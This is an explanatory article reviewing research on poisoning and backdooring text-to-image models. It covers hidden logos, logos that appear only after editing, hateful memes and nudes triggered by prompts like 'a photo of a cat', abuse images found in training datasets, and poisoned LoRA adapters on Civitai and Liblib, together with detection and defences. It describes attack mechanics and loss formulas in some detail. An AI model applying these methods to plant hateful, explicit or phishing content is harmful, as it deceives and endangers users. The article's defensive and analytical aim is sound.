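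When the researchers showed GPT-4o several pictures in one conversation, it recognised the logo in later pictures after finding it in one. Joining four pictures into one and asking about them together also often worked, but GPT-4o missed some of the poisoned pictures. These are a few examples with no detection rates, so they show only that the approach can work.

How many pictures a reviewer has to see depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose that someone notices a logo as soon as it occurs twice in a random sample of n pictures, and that a share p of the dataset contains it. The chance of at least two is

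1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A random sample of 20 pictures has a 98% chance of including at least two poisoned ones at a poisoning rate of 25%, but only a 26% chance at a rate of 5% and a 2% chance at 1%. The trigger-free attack needs a high rate, so a small sample can easily expose it if the reviewer looks for repeated logos. The versions with a trigger are much harder to find this way. A reviewer would find them more easily by grouping the pictures by the words in their captions and looking at, for example, 20 pictures of backpacks together.

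Jang and colleagues consider GPT-4o too expensive for checking large collections in this way and leave a more efficient method to future work. A program might be able to use the tools from their attack to cut out everything in the dataset that looks like a logo, group the pieces by similarity and show a person the largest groups. These would also include well-known brands, so the person would have to decide which logos belong in the dataset.

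Another option is to check the pictures the trained model generates. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned pictures on their training data and on the same number of generated pictures, and all three did better on the generated ones. The gain was sometimes tiny, but in one test the chance of ranking a poisoned picture above a clean one rose from 87% to 99%. They attribute the improvement to amplification, so it may not carry over to trigger-free logos, which appear less often in the output than in the training data. Looking at a few dozen outputs side by side would still be worthwhile, because it takes only minutes.

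### Logos that appear only after editing

An attacker can also add a logo to a picture without poisoning the training data. Some image services save computing time by reusing stored work from earlier, similar prompts. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can fill that store with prompts that contain a logo. As in the attacks described so far, the user can see the logo in the finished picture, but *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to delay its appearance.

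The attack exploits the fact that people often make a picture with one model and edit it with another. Suppose someone generates a picture of a dog against a dark background that contains a large, hidden Mercedes-Benz logo. The logo's red, green and blue values differ from their surroundings by only 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the user doesn't see it. The user then asks an editing service such as Gemini to show the dog driving a car. The editing model redraws the entire picture, and the faint logo influences the result, so the car comes out as a Mercedes. The user can't easily tell whether the generator or the editor caused this.

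The logo appears far more often when the background is plain and the edit suits the brand. On a busy background, the logo gets lost among other details, and the editor hardly ever drew it when the variety of colours in the picture exceeded a certain level. A hidden Mercedes-Benz logo became visible in 45% of cases when the user asked for a car, but in only 4% when the user asked for a bag.

In the first of two attack scenarios, the attacker runs a cheap or free image service. The service adds instructions to the user's prompt that produce a picture with a large empty background, then hides the logo there. Sun and colleagues tried this with the logos of Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's and with two designs of their own. For each logo, they picked 100 pairs of generation and editing prompts from a public dataset. The logo appeared in 52.3% of the pictures edited with Gemini 2.5 Flash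 and 36.5% of those edited with GPT Image 1.5, an average of 44.4%, compared with 2.7% without the attack. The well-known logos appeared more often than the researchers' own designs, probably because the editing models had learned which products go with which brand.

A language model selected the prompt pairs for their relevance to the logo, so the 44.4% applies only to edits that suit the brand. The overall rate would be much lower on a service whose users request many kinds of edits. A patient attacker might accept that, because the hidden logo does not harm the other pictures and stays in them for later edits.

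The logo also has to be faint enough to go unnoticed. According to a standard model of human vision, people would see none of the six logos at a difference of 1 or 2, and all of them at 4 or more. Stronger and larger logos worked better, so keeping the logo hidden makes the attack somewhat less effective.

In the second scenario, the attacker publishes a poisoned version of the generator FLUX, which the victim runs on their own computer, so no dishonest service is needed. Teaching a model to draw a nearly invisible logo was difficult because training mainly rewards getting the obvious things right, and a difference of 2 in the background barely affects the loss. When Sun and colleagues trained models with the method from *Silent Branding Attack*, logos appeared only for Apple and McDonald's, and all of them were visible. Their own method first teaches the model to draw small subjects on large,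 plain backgrounds. It then teaches the logo as a strong pattern and gradually fades it.

They report a success rate of 32.2% for this scenario and describe it as the share of edited pictures that the attack pollutes. This overstates the attack's success, because the figure covers only cases in which the poisoned model had hidden a logo in the picture, which it did not always do. The logo appeared after editing in about 44% of those cases, practically the same rate as with the dishonest service. In roughly a quarter of these successes the logo had already been visible before editing, and excluding them gives 32.2%. How the hidden logo got into the picture therefore seems to make little difference to whether it appears after editing. The poisoned model is mainly less reliable at inserting the logo and keeping it invisible.

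Both editing models were commercial products, and the attacker had no access to either. Newer versions may react differently to faint shapes. The researchers did not test whether the logo survives when a user saves the picture as a compressed JPEG or takes a screenshot of it before editing, as people often do.

### Redrawing the background

The attack needs a plain background, so Sun and colleagues removed the logo by replacing the background. Before the picture goes to the editor, one program marks the smooth areas and an inpainting model repaints them. Neither step requires knowing which logo to look for. They report that no logo appeared in 87.4% of cases for the dishonest service and 92.3% for the poisoned model.

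Those percentages overstate the repair's effect, because many pictures would have shown no logo even without it. If the 87.4% refers to all edited pictures, the repair reduced the share with a logo from 44.4% to 12.6%. That is a large drop, but 12.6% is still well above the 2.7% without an attack. Apple's logo was the hardest to remove, probably because editing models sometimes add it on their own.

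The repair also changes a picture that the user may have been happy with. The new pictures matched their prompts about as well as before, but this is weak evidence that the backgrounds stayed the same. A changed background would matter to someone who had chosen a particular shade for a poster. An attacker who knew about the repair could try hiding the logo in the subject of the picture, such as on a plain coat, which the program would leave alone. The repair would be even less likely to remove a logo from a busier part of the picture, but the editor would probably ignore the logo there too.

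## Hateful and explicit images from harmless prompts

An attacker can also make an everyday prompt produce an image meant to hurt people. In a study first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to generate hateful memes from the prompt "a photo of a cat".

In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and passes on the finished model. A company that wants to run an image service downloads this model from a site such as Hugging Face, or has paid the attacker to train it. The attacker wants one prompt to produce a hateful meme and all others to produce normal pictures, because a company that sees memes during testing won't put the model online. The most useful prompt is one that the people the attacker wants to hurt are likely to type. Wu and colleagues mention pairing "a photo of a kippah" with an antisemitic meme, but they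 avoided testing such pairs and used cats and dogs instead.

They chose memes because safety classifiers often miss them. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker rates Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that racist groups have adopted, as safe. Another classifier recognises five kinds of unsafe image with over 90% accuracy overall, but classifies only 44% of hateful memes correctly. Memes are harder to classify than nudity because their meaning depends on who has been using them and against whom, and little of that is visible in the picture.

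### From five planted pictures to fifty

The researchers used four memes: Pepe the Frog, an antisemitic caricature called Happy Merchant, and two others known as Porky and Sheeeit. For each one they took 50 close variants from posts on the forum 4chan and captioned them all "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these, with 40 passes through the set, and generated 100 pictures from the same prompt. Then they measured how much the results looked like the meme:

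S = (1/100) Σₖ cos(E(xₖ), E(x*))

Here x* is the meme, xₖ is one of the 100 generated pictures, and E is the image encoder of BLIP, a program that relates pictures to text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Five planted pictures were enough to make the generated pictures resemble Happy Merchant, with a similarity of 77.3%. With the same number, Pepe the Frog reached only 52.9%, and some generated pictures still showed real or cartoon cats. With 20 planted pictures, the generated pictures closely resembled the meme in all four cases. Planting more than 20 increased the similarity less and less.

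These percentages measure average resemblance, not the share of pictures that show the meme, so they can't be compared with the rates for copied pictures or logos. Even unrelated pictures score well above zero on this measure. The unpoisoned model's pictures of cats and trucks score 60.5% against each other. Wu and colleagues don't report how the unpoisoned model's cats score against each meme, so part of the gap between 77.3% and 52.9% may arise only because ordinary pictures resemble one meme more than the other.

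The attack worked as well when prompts asked for "an image" or "a picture" of a cat as when they asked for a photo. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 gave similar results, between 79.7% and 82.4%.

### Memes in answer to "dog", "truck" and "airplane"

The attacker's second goal was harder to reach. The model also drew Happy Merchant when Wu and colleagues asked for a dog, a truck or an airplane, though no planted caption mentioned any of these. They then generated pictures from 2,000 everyday captions and used FID to compare them with real photographs. With 20 Happy Merchant pictures planted, the FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9, which a careful company would notice. (FID depends on the number and kind of pictures used, so these values can't be compared with the single-digit ones for CIFAR-10.) Planting more pictures did more damage. In one case the FID was 46.8 with five planted pictures and 160.3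 with 50.

To explain the spread, the researchers measured the similarity between two concepts by having the unpoisoned model generate 100 pictures of each and comparing the two sets pair by pair. The more a concept's pictures resembled the model's pictures of cats, the more strongly that prompt produced the meme after poisoning. Trucks were the least similar to cats of the concepts they tried, at 60.5%, but apparently still similar enough for the meme to spread to them.

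This ranking covers only a handful of concepts, and there may be a second cause. Every picture in the fine-tuning set showed the meme, so the model could lower its loss by drawing the meme whatever the prompt was, as with the toy that no caption mentioned in the logo experiments. All the test prompts also began with "a photo of a", like the planted captions. But that phrase can't explain everything, because the damage also appeared with the 2,000 everyday captions, which varied in wording. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also describes backdoor effects that spread from a trigger to words with similar encodings.

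### One clean picture

Wu and colleagues limited the spread by adding one ordinary photograph of a dog, captioned as a dog, to the 20 memes. The model again drew normal dogs, as well as normal trucks and airplanes, which were not in the fine-tuning set. The FID fell to 49.4. "A photo of a cat" still produced the meme, but the attack was slightly weaker, with the similarity for cats dropping by an average of 5.4 points over five runs.

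The clean picture has to show something closely related to the target. When the researchers used ten pictures of cartoon cars in place of the dog, images generated from dog prompts still scored 80.2% similarity to the meme, compared with 81.2% for cat prompts. Evidently the model had learned to treat cars differently from cats without learning to do the same for dogs.

After the clean photograph was added, the generated pictures changed from memes to dogs, but their similarity to the Happy Merchant meme fell by only 10.9 points. If the similarity started at around 80%, an ordinary picture of a dog scores nearly 70%. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different runs and the clean photograph may not have worked fully in all of them. If it is about right, the 77.3% for five planted pictures is not far above what a harmless photograph would score, and the sample pictures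 are better evidence of success than the similarity score.

### Captions close to the planted picture

An attacker who chooses a prompt to suit the meme needs fewer memes. Wu and colleagues had a captioning program describe each meme and used the main noun phrase as the target. Five pictures of Pepe the Frog captioned "a photo of a cartoon frog" gave a similarity of 84.9%, while five captioned as dogs gave 49.3%. The model already draws something like Pepe when asked for a cartoon frog, so training has much less to change. For the same reason, some of the 84.9% similarity would presumably be there without poisoning.

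Fewer planted pictures also disturb the rest of the model less. The table shows the FID for each meme, against 40.4 for the unpoisoned model:

| Meme | 20 memes as cats, one clean dog | Five memes with a close caption | The same five, one clean cartoon dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe the Frog | 42.1 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Happy Merchant | 49.4 | 44.2 | 41.9 |
| Porky | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Sheeeit | 42.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 |

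A company that relied on FID would see nothing suspicious in the last column. Without the clean picture, some of the memes' features still appeared in other cartoons, but FID on everyday captions barely reflects this. The clean picture also weakened the attack less here, lowering the similarity for Happy Merchant's own prompt by only 1.7 points.

In exchange, the attacker can no longer choose the prompt. Far fewer people ask for a cartoon frog than for a cat, and those who do may not be the people the attacker wants to reach.

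### Sexual imagery

The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 planted nudes and one clean picture. In the sample pictures they report, the cat prompt produced nudes and the dog prompt produced dogs. This shows that the method isn't limited to cartoons, but they give no success rate, so it's unclear how reliably it works. Stable Diffusion 2's developers had used an automatic filter to remove explicit pictures from its training data, but it couldn't remove pictures that someone else added afterwards.

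A classifier is more likely to recognise an explicit image than a hateful meme. A service that checks every image it generates might therefore block most of the explicit ones, and users would not know why a harmless prompt, such as one for a picture of a cat, had failed.

### Twenty pictures out of how many?

The five or twenty planted pictures made up almost all of the training data in these experiments. Twenty memes and one dog picture give a poisoning rate of 95%, and the model went through the set 40 times. The same 20 memes would be 2% of a fine-tuning set of 1,000 pictures and 0.000005% of LAION-400M. Wu and colleagues did not test such mixtures, and their attacker does not need them.

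*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment closer to the situation of an attacker who can only publish pictures and hope that a developer collects them. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 100,000 steps on LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection of web pictures, and planted 1% of the examples to tie a trigger to unwanted content. This worked, but 1% of a web-scale dataset is more than a million pictures. The number of planted pictures in Wu and colleagues' experiments can't be converted into a rate for this kind of training, because ordinary pictures with similar captions compete with the planted ones. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues described here, the attacker faced at most one competitor.

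### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Unsafe pictures also get into training data without an attacker. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared the dataset with lists of known images, using exact fingerprints and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints still match after small changes to a picture. Classifiers and a search for similar pictures turned up further candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the pictures came from many places, including mainstream social media and adult video sites.

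LAION (2024) explains that, after withdrawing the dataset, it obtained about 16 million fingerprints of known images and links from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It compared these with fingerprints of the dataset's pictures, which it had computed in 2023 after Carlini and colleagues warned that strangers could poison the dataset by swapping the pictures behind its links. The comparison let LAION find illegal pictures without opening any links.

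LAION removed 2,236 links that matched the lists, or 0.000038% of the dataset. It calls this number an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the limit applies only to images that the lists could match. Exact fingerprints miss altered copies, and the lists don't include unreported images. LAION therefore also removed 65 million pictures that were accompanied by suspicious keywords and that an automatic detector rated as almost certainly unsafe. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million. LAION concludes that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommends that anyone building such a dataset also obtain the lists.

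This contamination differs from poisoning in ways that affect a model's output. The links made up a tiny share of the data, and the pictures had no common caption connecting them to a harmless prompt. According to 404 Media, the Stanford report conceded that their presence does not necessarily have a drastic influence on what a model draws. A model can also combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures. The harm to the children in the pictures doesn't depend on what a model draws, since every download of the dataset made new copies.

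Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. In August 2024 Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway had just taken down one of them, an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it.

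### Later findings

Researchers use NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 pictures, to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the pictures were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. That is about one in a thousand, compared with one confirmed image in nearly six million for LAION-5B. Some of the detectors meant to keep explicit pictures out of training data were therefore trained on illegal images. A website had offered NudeNet for download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

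In 2025 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, received 1.5 million reports related to AI. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. These were unconfirmed matches from Amazon's scans of its training data for known images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the press had misread the figures for the first half of the year as showing a huge amount of AI-generated imagery. Amazon says it removed the material before training and set its scanner so loosely that many of the matches were false, as The Star reported in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

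Amazon did not say where the pictures came from, so investigators could do nothing with the reports. The missing information would also make it harder to find out whether a picture had been scraped by accident or planted. Other companies also scan, and NCMEC counts more than 12,000 reports from them about training data, although one of its officials had earlier told reporters of only "a handful".

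### Defences against planted output

Researchers have tested few defences on models poisoned to produce unsafe images. Wu and colleagues tried the simplest one, which is to fine-tune the poisoned model further on unrelated images. They used ten pictures of a cartoon racing car. The model learned to draw the car but still drew the meme when prompted for cats, with a similarity of over 75%. A company would probably fine-tune on many more pictures, and the result might well be different if some of them showed cats.

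Wu and colleagues recommend checking finished pictures with classifiers trained on known memes, and updating the classifiers as new memes appear. They also suggest that services collect complaints and retrain the model on the affected prompts with clean pictures. They expect this to reduce the risk effectively, but they didn't test it. Checking finished pictures seems sound for catalogued memes, since a classifier that looks only at the output doesn't need to know the trigger. An image classifier that OpenAI (2026) documented in November 2026 could help with abuse imagery that isn't on any list.

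A company that receives a finished model cannot filter its training data. Developers who train their own models can, but the evidence on how well filtering works comes from content that nobody planted deliberately. Cretu (2025) tested whether removing all pictures of children from a dataset would stop a model from producing abuse imagery, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Current detectors missed some of the children. Even when only a small percentage of them remained, generating the stand-in took just a few more attempts than without the filter.

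Prompt filters have a more basic problem, which is that a prompt like "A photo of a cat" has no harmful meaning to detect. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) depends on finding harmful meaning in the prompt, and then edits the matching part of the picture. Chew and colleagues instead rewrite every prompt to remove the trigger, using very different wording that should still lead to a similar picture. This substantially reduced the success of backdoors, especially those planted in the text encoder. Against Wu and colleagues' attack, the new prompt would have to produce a cat while avoiding both "cat" and everything the model treats as similar.

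The most thorough tests concern concept removal, in which a developer retrains a model so that it can no longer draw something, such as nudity or a particular celebrity. Braun and colleagues first tied triggers to such content, then applied six removal methods, three of them designed to resist circumvention. None reliably broke the link between trigger and content. After removal, the trigger brought back a celebrity's face in up to 82% of cases and an object in up to 94%, and it increased explicit content by up to 16 times. When the attacker had only planted training data, that increase was up to six times. These are the highest results among many combinations, and a multiple can be large when the starting rate is very low.

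The removal methods mostly work on prompts that name the unwanted content and on others that already lead the model to produce it. A planted trigger is another way to produce that content, and the developer doesn't know to look for it. In the main tests, the trigger was a meaningless string of letters that no ordinary user would type. The danger in that case is more that someone who knows the string can recover forbidden content from a model its developer believes is clean than that an ordinary user will see it by accident.

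## Poisoned adapters on model-sharing sites

An attacker who publishes a poisoned adapter can check that the hidden behaviour works before uploading the file, and the victim only has to load it. By contrast, an attacker who plants pictures in someone else's dataset can't know how the developer will filter them or how long the training will run. Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe the same risk for language models in *LoRATK*. They note that people rarely adopt a base model from an unknown source but are much more willing to try a stranger's adapter, because doing so takes almost no effort.

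### Personalization as a cheap backdoor

Early backdoors in image generators required hundreds of captioned pictures and long training. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that four to six pictures and a few minutes were enough. Personalization teaches a model to connect a few photographs with a name, so an attacker only has to supply the wrong name. If the photographs show a particular dog and the name is "beautiful car", the model draws that dog when someone asks for a beautiful car.

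The attack worked much better with textual inversion than with DreamBooth. Textual inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, so the trigger gets its own vector. In ten combinations of trigger and hidden object, at least 99% of the pictures showed the hidden object, and the models generated ordinary things as well as before. DreamBooth builds the trigger from existing entries. Its success rate varied from 44% to 100%, and it damaged the models badly. When prompted for a plain backpack, the poisoned models generated a recognisable one only 9% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the clean model. Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to a conflict in the training, which requires the same words to stand for both their usual object and the attacker's.

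They thought victims would struggle to find a new dictionary entry among tens of thousands of old ones. That seems too pessimistic for models based on Stable Diffusion, because anyone can compare their dictionaries with the public original. A bigger limitation is that the attacker in this scenario publishes a whole model, so victims must replace the one they already use.

### "Cool car" and "car"

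*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MasqLoRA, an attack that hides a backdoor in a useful adapter, such as one that draws a particular sports car when the prompt mentions a car. If the prompt says "cool car", the adapter produces a cat, or in other versions a dog or a plane. Someone who tests only the advertised function won't find the backdoor, but an ordinary user could easily type the trigger.

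The researchers first tried ordinary training on a mixed set in which 30% of the examples were poisoned, but the trigger worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The text encoder gives "cool car" and "car" very similar vectors, so the poisoned and clean pictures pull the same weights in opposite directions. An adapter is poorly suited to separating them because its two thin tables can express only fairly simple changes. Lyu and colleagues compare the adapter to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual variation through and blocks abrupt jumps, such as drawing a car for one phrase and a cat for a nearly identical one.

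MasqLoRA moves the two phrases apart before they reach the image network. It trains the text encoder as well, with an extra loss for the trigger:

L = (1 − s₁)² + (1 + s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the cosine similarities of the trigger's new vector to the original vectors for "cat" and "car", respectively. The first term is smallest when the new vector points the same way as the one for "cat", and the second when it points directly away from the one for "car". Both terms could be zero only if the vectors for "cat" and "car" pointed in opposite directions, so training reaches a compromise. The image network can already draw a cat from a vector close to the one for "cat", so it has little to learn. MasqLoRA also gives the poisoned pictures more weight at high noise levels, where the model sets the overall layout.

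With the same 30% of the training set poisoned, the trigger now worked 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. These rates are averages over the three hidden objects, with 5,000 pictures for each. The comparison with ordinary training isn't quite fair, since the MasqLoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had nearly twice as many weights (28 million against 15 million). But the two adapters were much closer in size on SDXL, and ordinary training did no better. The success rate was also low when the researchers removed the extra loss from MasqLoRA. The new vector therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, as it did for textual inversion.

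In a second test, Lyu and colleagues hid six kinds of unsafe image, including gore and nudity, in adapters for artistic styles. The trigger was a phrase people commonly add to prompts to ask for better quality. It worked between 75% and 88% of the time. They say the advertised styles did not noticeably suffer, but they give no figures for clean versions of these adapters.

MasqLoRA may work less well on newer generators. *LoRango* (2026) retested it and found that it succeeded 90% of the time on SDXL, but in only 4 of 20 pictures on Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 on FLUX. With so few pictures, the true rates on the two newer models could be anywhere from about 6% to 49%. One possible reason for the drop is that both newer models also process the prompt with a second, much larger kind of text encoder.

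### Why a logo is easier to plant

Ordinary training failed to connect "cool car" with a cat even when 30% of the examples were poisoned. In the logo experiments, poisoning only 5% of the pictures put the logo on nearly half the pictures of backpacks. The trigger's similarity to a normal phrase can't fully explain this difference, because adding "4K, high quality" to a caption also hardly changes its meaning, and that trigger worked almost as well.

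The content the model has to draw probably matters more. Adding a logo to a backpack changes little of the picture, so the adapter learns mostly the same thing from the clean and poisoned pictures. A cat and a sports car have almost nothing in common, so whatever the adapter learns from one group of pictures makes it worse at the other. The task is simpler still without a trigger, because the adapter makes the same kind of change for every prompt. Lyu and colleagues say adapters easily learn broad, smooth changes like this.

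*Silent Branding Attack* similarly contrasts its logo attack with methods such as Nightshade. When prompted for a dog playing in a pool, a model poisoned by those methods generates the attacker's cat and no pool, while one poisoned by the logo attack still generates the requested scene.

The two success rates also measure different things. The logo attack succeeds if a detector finds the logo in one small patch of the image, while MasqLoRA succeeds only if it replaces the picture's main subject.

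### Hidden brands and secret keys

Chen and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonLoRA, for two kinds of attacker. One wants to reach ordinary users by linking a common word to a brand or propaganda. In the experiments, the word "sportswear" in a prompt produced the Nike logo, and another everyday word added the address of a made-up phishing site to the picture. The other wants an adapter that looks harmless but produces sexual or bloody images when someone types a secret key. This attacker could sell the key, or use it to make a platform's own image service produce forbidden pictures.

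To insert the brand or the web address, PoisonLoRA starts from a popular adapter. The attacker generates fewer than 20 pictures with it and adds the logo or address to copies of them. The attacker then trains a new adapter to match the original's noise predictions for ordinary captions and to reproduce the altered copies when the caption contains the chosen word. To add the secret key, the attacker uses no pictures and edits the layers where the prompt enters the image network, so that the key has the same effect as a word that a platform would block. On one adapter, this edit took 17 seconds, compared with about five minutes for normal training.

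To cope with whatever base model and strength the user chooses, PoisonLoRA trains the adapter to work even when its weights are slightly wrong:

minimise over Δ the largest value of L(W + α(Δ + δ)) for any δ of size up to ρ

W stands for the base model's weights, Δ for the adapter's weight change, α for its strength and δ for an error in the adapter. This helps because switching to a similar base model has the same effect as such an error. If the user's base model differs from W by u, and the strength differs from α by a, the combined weights are

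W + u + (α + a)Δ = W + α(Δ + δ), with δ = (u + aΔ)/α

An adapter that tolerates every error up to size ρ therefore also tolerates every change of base model and strength that amounts to an error up to that size. The formula also shows that a change of base model matters more when α is low. In practice, the training program takes one step in the direction that increases the loss fastest instead of finding the worst error, so the method gives no guarantee.

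Chen and colleagues tried each hidden function in five adapters. The Nike logo appeared in 91% to 96% of pictures when the prompt contained both the planted word and the word for the adapter's style. The web address appeared in 86% to 98%. The secret keys produced sexual images in 85% to 99% of attempts and bloody ones in 90% to 100%. Without poisoning, "sportswear" produced a Nike logo in 4% to 11% of pictures, depending on the adapter. GPT-4o judged the pictures, and people rechecked only those it had counted as failures, which may have raised the rates slightly.

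Earlier methods, including ordinary poisoned training and those of Huang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, hardly worked in this setting. The researchers tested them with 50 training pictures, ten of them poisoned. None produced the Nike logo in more than 7.4% of pictures, no better than an unpoisoned adapter, or any other hidden content in more than 2%. However, many of these methods were designed for much larger datasets or for changing the whole model, and the researchers did not test *Silent Branding Attack*, the most obvious method to compare for logos.

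### Changing the strength, the mix and the base model

Chen and colleagues describe PoisonLoRA as robust across a wide range of strengths. This is true of the brand but less so of the web address, as their results for one line-drawing adapter show:

| Strength α | Logo, planted word | Logo, ordinary prompt | Address, planted word | Address, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
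| 0.8 | 82% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 2% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 0% | 96% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 6% | 86% | 66% |

A user who lowers the adapter's strength to 0.8 would rarely see the web address. At a strength of 1.5, the address would appear in two thirds of pictures, whatever the prompt, and the user would probably delete the adapter. The hidden behaviour works as intended only in a narrow range of strengths, although that range may well include the one the uploader recommends.

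Users also merge adapters and share the result. Merging a poisoned adapter with a clean one at equal weight left the address's success rate at 98%, and giving the clean one 1.5 times the poisoned one's weight reduced it to 75%. Chen and colleagues also merged in more adapters one at a time, and the planted word still worked in every picture. They write in their abstract that the attack survived more than five remixes, but their experiment stopped at five.

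The researchers presumably added the adapters together without reducing their strength. Averaging them at each merge would soon have pushed the poisoned adapter's strength well below 0.7, where, judging by the table, a perfect score would have been unlikely. Someone who averages adapters would weaken both the attack and the style they wanted to keep.

The attack also worked on base models it had not been trained on. Success rates were 94% to 100% for three such models on Civitai and 83% to 100% for four on Liblib, a Chinese platform. All seven appear to be variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so these results are not evidence that the attack works on SDXL or FLUX.

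### Tests on Civitai and Liblib

Chen and colleagues tested whether the platforms would detect poisoned adapters by uploading those with the hidden brand and web address. They left out the sexual and bloody versions because the platforms forbid such content. The platforms' checks missed every file, and both platforms' own image services ran the adapters and produced the planted content. The researchers kept the files private and deleted them afterwards, so other users could not have reported them. They don't claim that the adapters would have survived later scans or user reports.

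The adapters produced their planted content by accident more often on the platforms than in the laboratory. The web address never appeared under ordinary prompts, but the Nike logo did, at a rate that depended on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. With the clean adapter's rate subtracted, the logo appeared in 8% to 24% of pictures on Civitai and 12% to 27% on Liblib. The paper describes accidental activation as near zero, which doesn't fit these figures. A user who kept finding Nike logos in unrelated pictures would surely notice, though they might blame the base model.

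Nothing else about the pictures would make a user suspicious. When people compared pictures from the poisoned and original adapters side by side on Civitai, they chose the poisoned version 40% to 60% of the time.

The researchers also ran a small pilot to see whether anyone would download an unknown copy of a popular adapter. They published harmless copies, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours, so people can quickly start using a stranger's file. The pilot didn't measure how many of them would merge a poisoned file and upload the result. The paper's comparison with a virus depends on that step, which the researchers simulated themselves.

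The researchers reported their findings to both platforms twice. Both platforms acknowledged the reports but gave no detailed plans for fixing the problem. The researchers say they will share their code only with people who can show that they need it for research or defence.

### Two adapters that work only together

A platform that tested each adapter thoroughly could still miss an attack split between two files. The 2024 study *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* had already split a backdoor between the text encoder and the image network, with the encoder turning the trigger into a signal that activates the network's part. *LoRango* splits the backdoor between two adapters. Each does something useful by itself, such as adding a style, but using them together triggers the backdoor, whatever the prompt.

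One adapter, called the signature, adds a faint pattern to the network's internal signals. The other, the payload, contains two opposing changes that normally cancel each other out. In simplified form, the payload's effect on a layer is

R ≈ u × [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

Here u is the change the attacker wants, b is a signal in the layer, and φ is a function that the layer applies to such signals. δ measures how well the signature's pattern matches the one the payload responds to. If the payload is alone or has the wrong partner, δ is close to zero, so the two terms in the brackets are nearly equal and almost nothing happens. With the right partner, δ is large and the attacker's change takes effect. The program that loads the adapters adds up their weight changes, but the network's layers multiply some signals by others, so two adapters can have a joint effect that neither has alone.

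Matched pairs of adapters produced the planted change in 97.9% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. One adapter from a pair, used alone, produced it in 2.8% to 4.6% of pictures. The attack still succeeded 87% to 99% of the time when four unrelated adapters were added. The success rates on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX were 95% and 80%, but each was measured on only 20 pictures.

Testing each adapter on its own therefore helps, but it isn't enough. At a rate of 2.8%, a test of 100 pictures has a 94% chance of including at least one with the planted change. But the program that judged the pictures in the experiment was checking for that specific change. A tester who didn't know what to look for would see a few odd pictures in a hundred, and generators produce those without an attack.

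Testing every pair of adapters is infeasible, since those that Civitai's users train in a typical month could form about 377 billion pairs. A platform that runs its own image service could instead test the combinations its users load, but it can't see what people combine on their own computers.

The attacker has a similar problem, since a user has to load both files. The attacker could recommend two of their own adapters as a set, but investigators would then know which pair to test.

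### Scanning the weights

Scanning an adapter's weights doesn't require guessing the trigger. Chen and colleagues tried an existing weight scanner, PEFTGuard, on PoisonLoRA. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. Its best accuracy was 84% when the training set included the same kind of hidden content, and 78% when it didn't.

In their tests, the scanner caught all 50 poisoned adapters in nearly every configuration, including those with new targets. Its mistakes were false alarms, on 16 of the 50 clean adapters with familiar targets and 22 of 50 with new ones. They nevertheless conclude that the scanner struggles to recognise poisoned adapters and that an attacker could probably evade it with a new target. At these false-alarm rates, scanning a month of Civitai's adapters would produce between 280,000 and 380,000 false alarms. A platform couldn't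 remove that many files, but it could use the scanner to decide which ones to test more closely.

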